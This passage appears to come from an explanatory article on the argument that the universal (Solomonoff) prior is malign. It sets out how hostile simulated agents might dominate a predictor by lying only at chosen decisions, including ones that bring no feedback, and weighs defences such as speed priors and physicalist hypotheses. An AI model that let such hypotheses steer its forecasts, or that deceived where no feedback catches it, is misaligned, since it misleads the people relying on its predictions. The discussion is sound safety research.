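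Wyeth still doubts that the agents would succeed. Adversaria would have to be simple, yet produce intelligent life fairly early, because a very late moment may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants would have to care a lot about other universes, have enough computing power to simulate them, and perhaps coordinate with rivals. Predictoria would have to be computable and able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", although the argument has no obvious logical flaw.

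### Whether the error bound rules out the attack

A commenter on Wyeth's post defended a computable version of Solomonoff prediction that considers only programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain time. Its regret relative to an L-bit program inside those limits is still at most about L bits, which the commenter took as a reason to expect sensible behaviour. Another commenter replied that a hostile hypothesis can stay well within the bound by predicting accurately almost all the time and making deliberately false predictions only at chosen moments.

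Suppose the straightforward program is 500 bits long, and hostile programs hold 99.9 per cent of the learner's weight when they all make the same false prediction. The learner gives the truth a probability of about 0.1 per cent and loses about 10 bits. The hostile programs then lose their weight, but the 500-bit bound on the learner's total loss allows about fifty such errors, and the agents may need only one.

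The second commenter also pointed out that a hypothesis can make false predictions about options the learner is unlikely to choose. If hostile programs predict that a good option would end in disaster, the learner avoids it and never discovers that the prediction was false. The programs therefore lose no weight and can do the same thing again.

A reviewer of Xu's post made a stronger claim for the bound. In a computable world, with enough data, no program can keep predicting better than the universal prior, so agents who keep lying must eventually lose their influence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that changing the programming language alters the number of mistakes only by a constant. But that constant can be large, and agents would be exploiting it if they targeted learners whose language gives the agents' universe a short description. The reviewer added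 that the guarantee no longer holds if the world depends on the predictor's output, because the predictor isn't computable and so the world isn't either. The reviewer expected this problem to disappear once researchers had a good theory of learners that are part of the world they predict.

According to a reply to the review, the remaining danger is in decisions made without feedback. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017) gives an example. People ask a predictor what someone who thinks for a year in a sealed room will write, and act on the answer before the year is over. Agents who recognised the situation could predict everything else correctly and lie only about this. The reply's author agreed that the problem wouldn't matter if every important decision brought feedback and left time to recover, and thought the problem unlikely to be very important in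 realistic cases.

### Whether an odd idea of simplicity is to blame

Xu calls the universal prior "very strange" and its notion of simplicity unintuitive, which suggests that a more ordinary prior might be safe. But in a review of the post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy says she thinks the attack would threaten any sufficiently powerful learner that prefers simple explanations and is "cartesian". A cartesian learner's hypotheses are about its own observations rather than about a world that contains it.

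A cartesian learner needs a bridge rule, which says how events in the world produce its observations. In the table of lengths, this rule is the 200 bits for picking out the sensor. Kosoy illustrates the problem with a highly intelligent being that wizards summon to save their world. The being can explain the world by simple laws, but those laws don't explain why it sees the world through its own eyes and not a milkmaid's. The hypothesis that someone is simulating the world from the being's point of view explains this. The being needs only to reason about what kinds of civilizations simple universes contain and what those civilizations would want, without running the simulation itself.

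David Matolcsi (2024) also separates the argument from the universal prior, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. Matolcsi imagines an AI system that honestly tries to predict the observable results of decisions. A government asks it whether to accept an alien civilization's territorial demands or go to war. If the system gave most of its probability to being in a simulation run by the aliens, its honest forecast would be whatever the aliens were likely to show it.

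Another commenter on Kosoy's review doubted that abstract arguments about other universes would persuade a sensible reasoner to do something terrible, and suggested that an AI system could stop and ask for help whenever a plan seemed good in some ways and awful in others. Kosoy answered that the hostile hypotheses would be astronomically more probable than the true one, so the system could take the truth into account only by stopping at every small doubt, and then it would never act. In the invented example, the straightforward program's share of the probability is about one in 10^34. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst of its most probable hypotheses, would exclude that program at any practical threshold. A later comment estimated that such methods would work only if the true hypothesis were within about 30 bits of the hostile ones.

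### Penalizing computation time

The speed prior gives less weight to programs that are longer or slower. If each doubling of the running time counts as one extra bit, a program of L bits that takes t steps scores L + log₂ t, and a lower score means more weight. The next table extends the invented example.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates our universe and reads the sensor | 500 | 2^400 | 900 |
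| Models only the sensor's surroundings | 700 | 2^40 | 740 |
| Simulates a universe with hostile agents | 387 | 2^450 | 837 |
| Reasons about hostile agents in general terms | 450 | 2^60 | 510 |

Without the last program, the penalty would solve the problem. The local model is the longest of the four, but it beats both programs that simulate universes. The learner loses the most accurate description of its world, but as a commenter on Wyeth's post observed, most sciences rely on approximations. The penalty also raises the limit on mistakes only slightly. For a rule of L bits that takes t steps, the limit rises from L to L + log₂ t, so a trillion steps add about 40 mistakes.

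*Some problems with making induction benign* argues that the last program, which reasons abstractly about the agents, could be both short and fast, so a time penalty alone wouldn't exclude it. A commenter objected that the program would still have to simulate the agents to find out what they would write. If that is right, the program would be slow too and the penalty would work, but nobody has proved either claim.

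Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, that even fast programs might be hostile. A program may solve a task by searching for a second program and then running it. Finding a fast second program can take more time than it saves, so the quickest solution overall may run one that wastes some computation, and an agent could use that computation for its own aims.

A harsher penalty might be safer. Christiano suggested that neural networks are probably safe if they never reuse a weight, because every extra step of computation then needs its own parameter. But image networks and language models reuse weights.

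### Telling the learner where it is

Other proposals are meant to remove the hostile program's advantage in picking out the learner. A comment on the 2017 post suggests letting hypotheses refer to the learner's own source code using only a few bits. A straightforward program could then search for the place where that code is running instead of describing the sensor. If this cut the 200 bits to 60, the straightforward program would take 360 bits, 27 fewer than the hostile one.

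Kosoy proposes infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which hypotheses describe the world itself and need no bridge rules. She says hostile hypotheses would remain but lose their astronomical advantage. Her critic in the comments doubted that this would bring the true hypothesis within 30 bits.

Neither proposal helps if the agents make real copies of the learner. According to the 2017 post, a civilization could build planets like the Earth, which the post calls zoos, and arrange for the learners there to receive the same observations as ours. A learner that knew it was a computer somewhere in the universe might then correctly conclude that it was probably in a zoo. Its designers could tell it to give more weight to places where its decisions have more influence, but they would have to specify in advance which parts of the universe matter. The agents could exploit any error in that specification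 by giving the zoos control over something it wrongly treated as important.

Xu suggests hiding the learner's preference instead. If the programming language that defines the prior depended on precise details of history, agents would have to simulate that history to know which version they faced. Otherwise, they couldn't concentrate on learners whose language favours them. The method fails if agents in some universes can simulate history with little compute or coordinate their attacks. It also has a drawback for real learners, since Neth's result means that the choice of language might permanently affect their predictions.

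### What a proof would have to show

Mathematicians have proved the error bounds, that changing the language has a limited effect, and that no computer can calculate the universal prior. The prior certainly includes programs that simulate simple universes. The rest of the argument consists of informal claims that intelligent agents arise in universes with very short descriptions, that they would try to influence other universes, that they could predict a learner's observations and control an output channel, and that their programs would outweigh the straightforward ones.

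A formal version of the argument would have to define a learner that the agents could reason about, either a computable one or one with access to something like a reflective oracle. It would also have to give a program whose agents do best by matching the learner's observations and later departing from them, and show that this program is at most a few bits longer than the shortest straightforward one. The agents would have to choose this deception because of their aims, since writing it into the program would add the bits that the program is supposed to save.

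To prove that a learner was safe, its designers would need a limit on the hostile programs' share of the weight at each important decision. If that share could never exceed 1 per cent, hostile programs could change the probability of any outcome by only about one percentage point. The existing bounds limit only the total error over the whole sequence, so they allow the share to be close to 100 per cent at an important decision.
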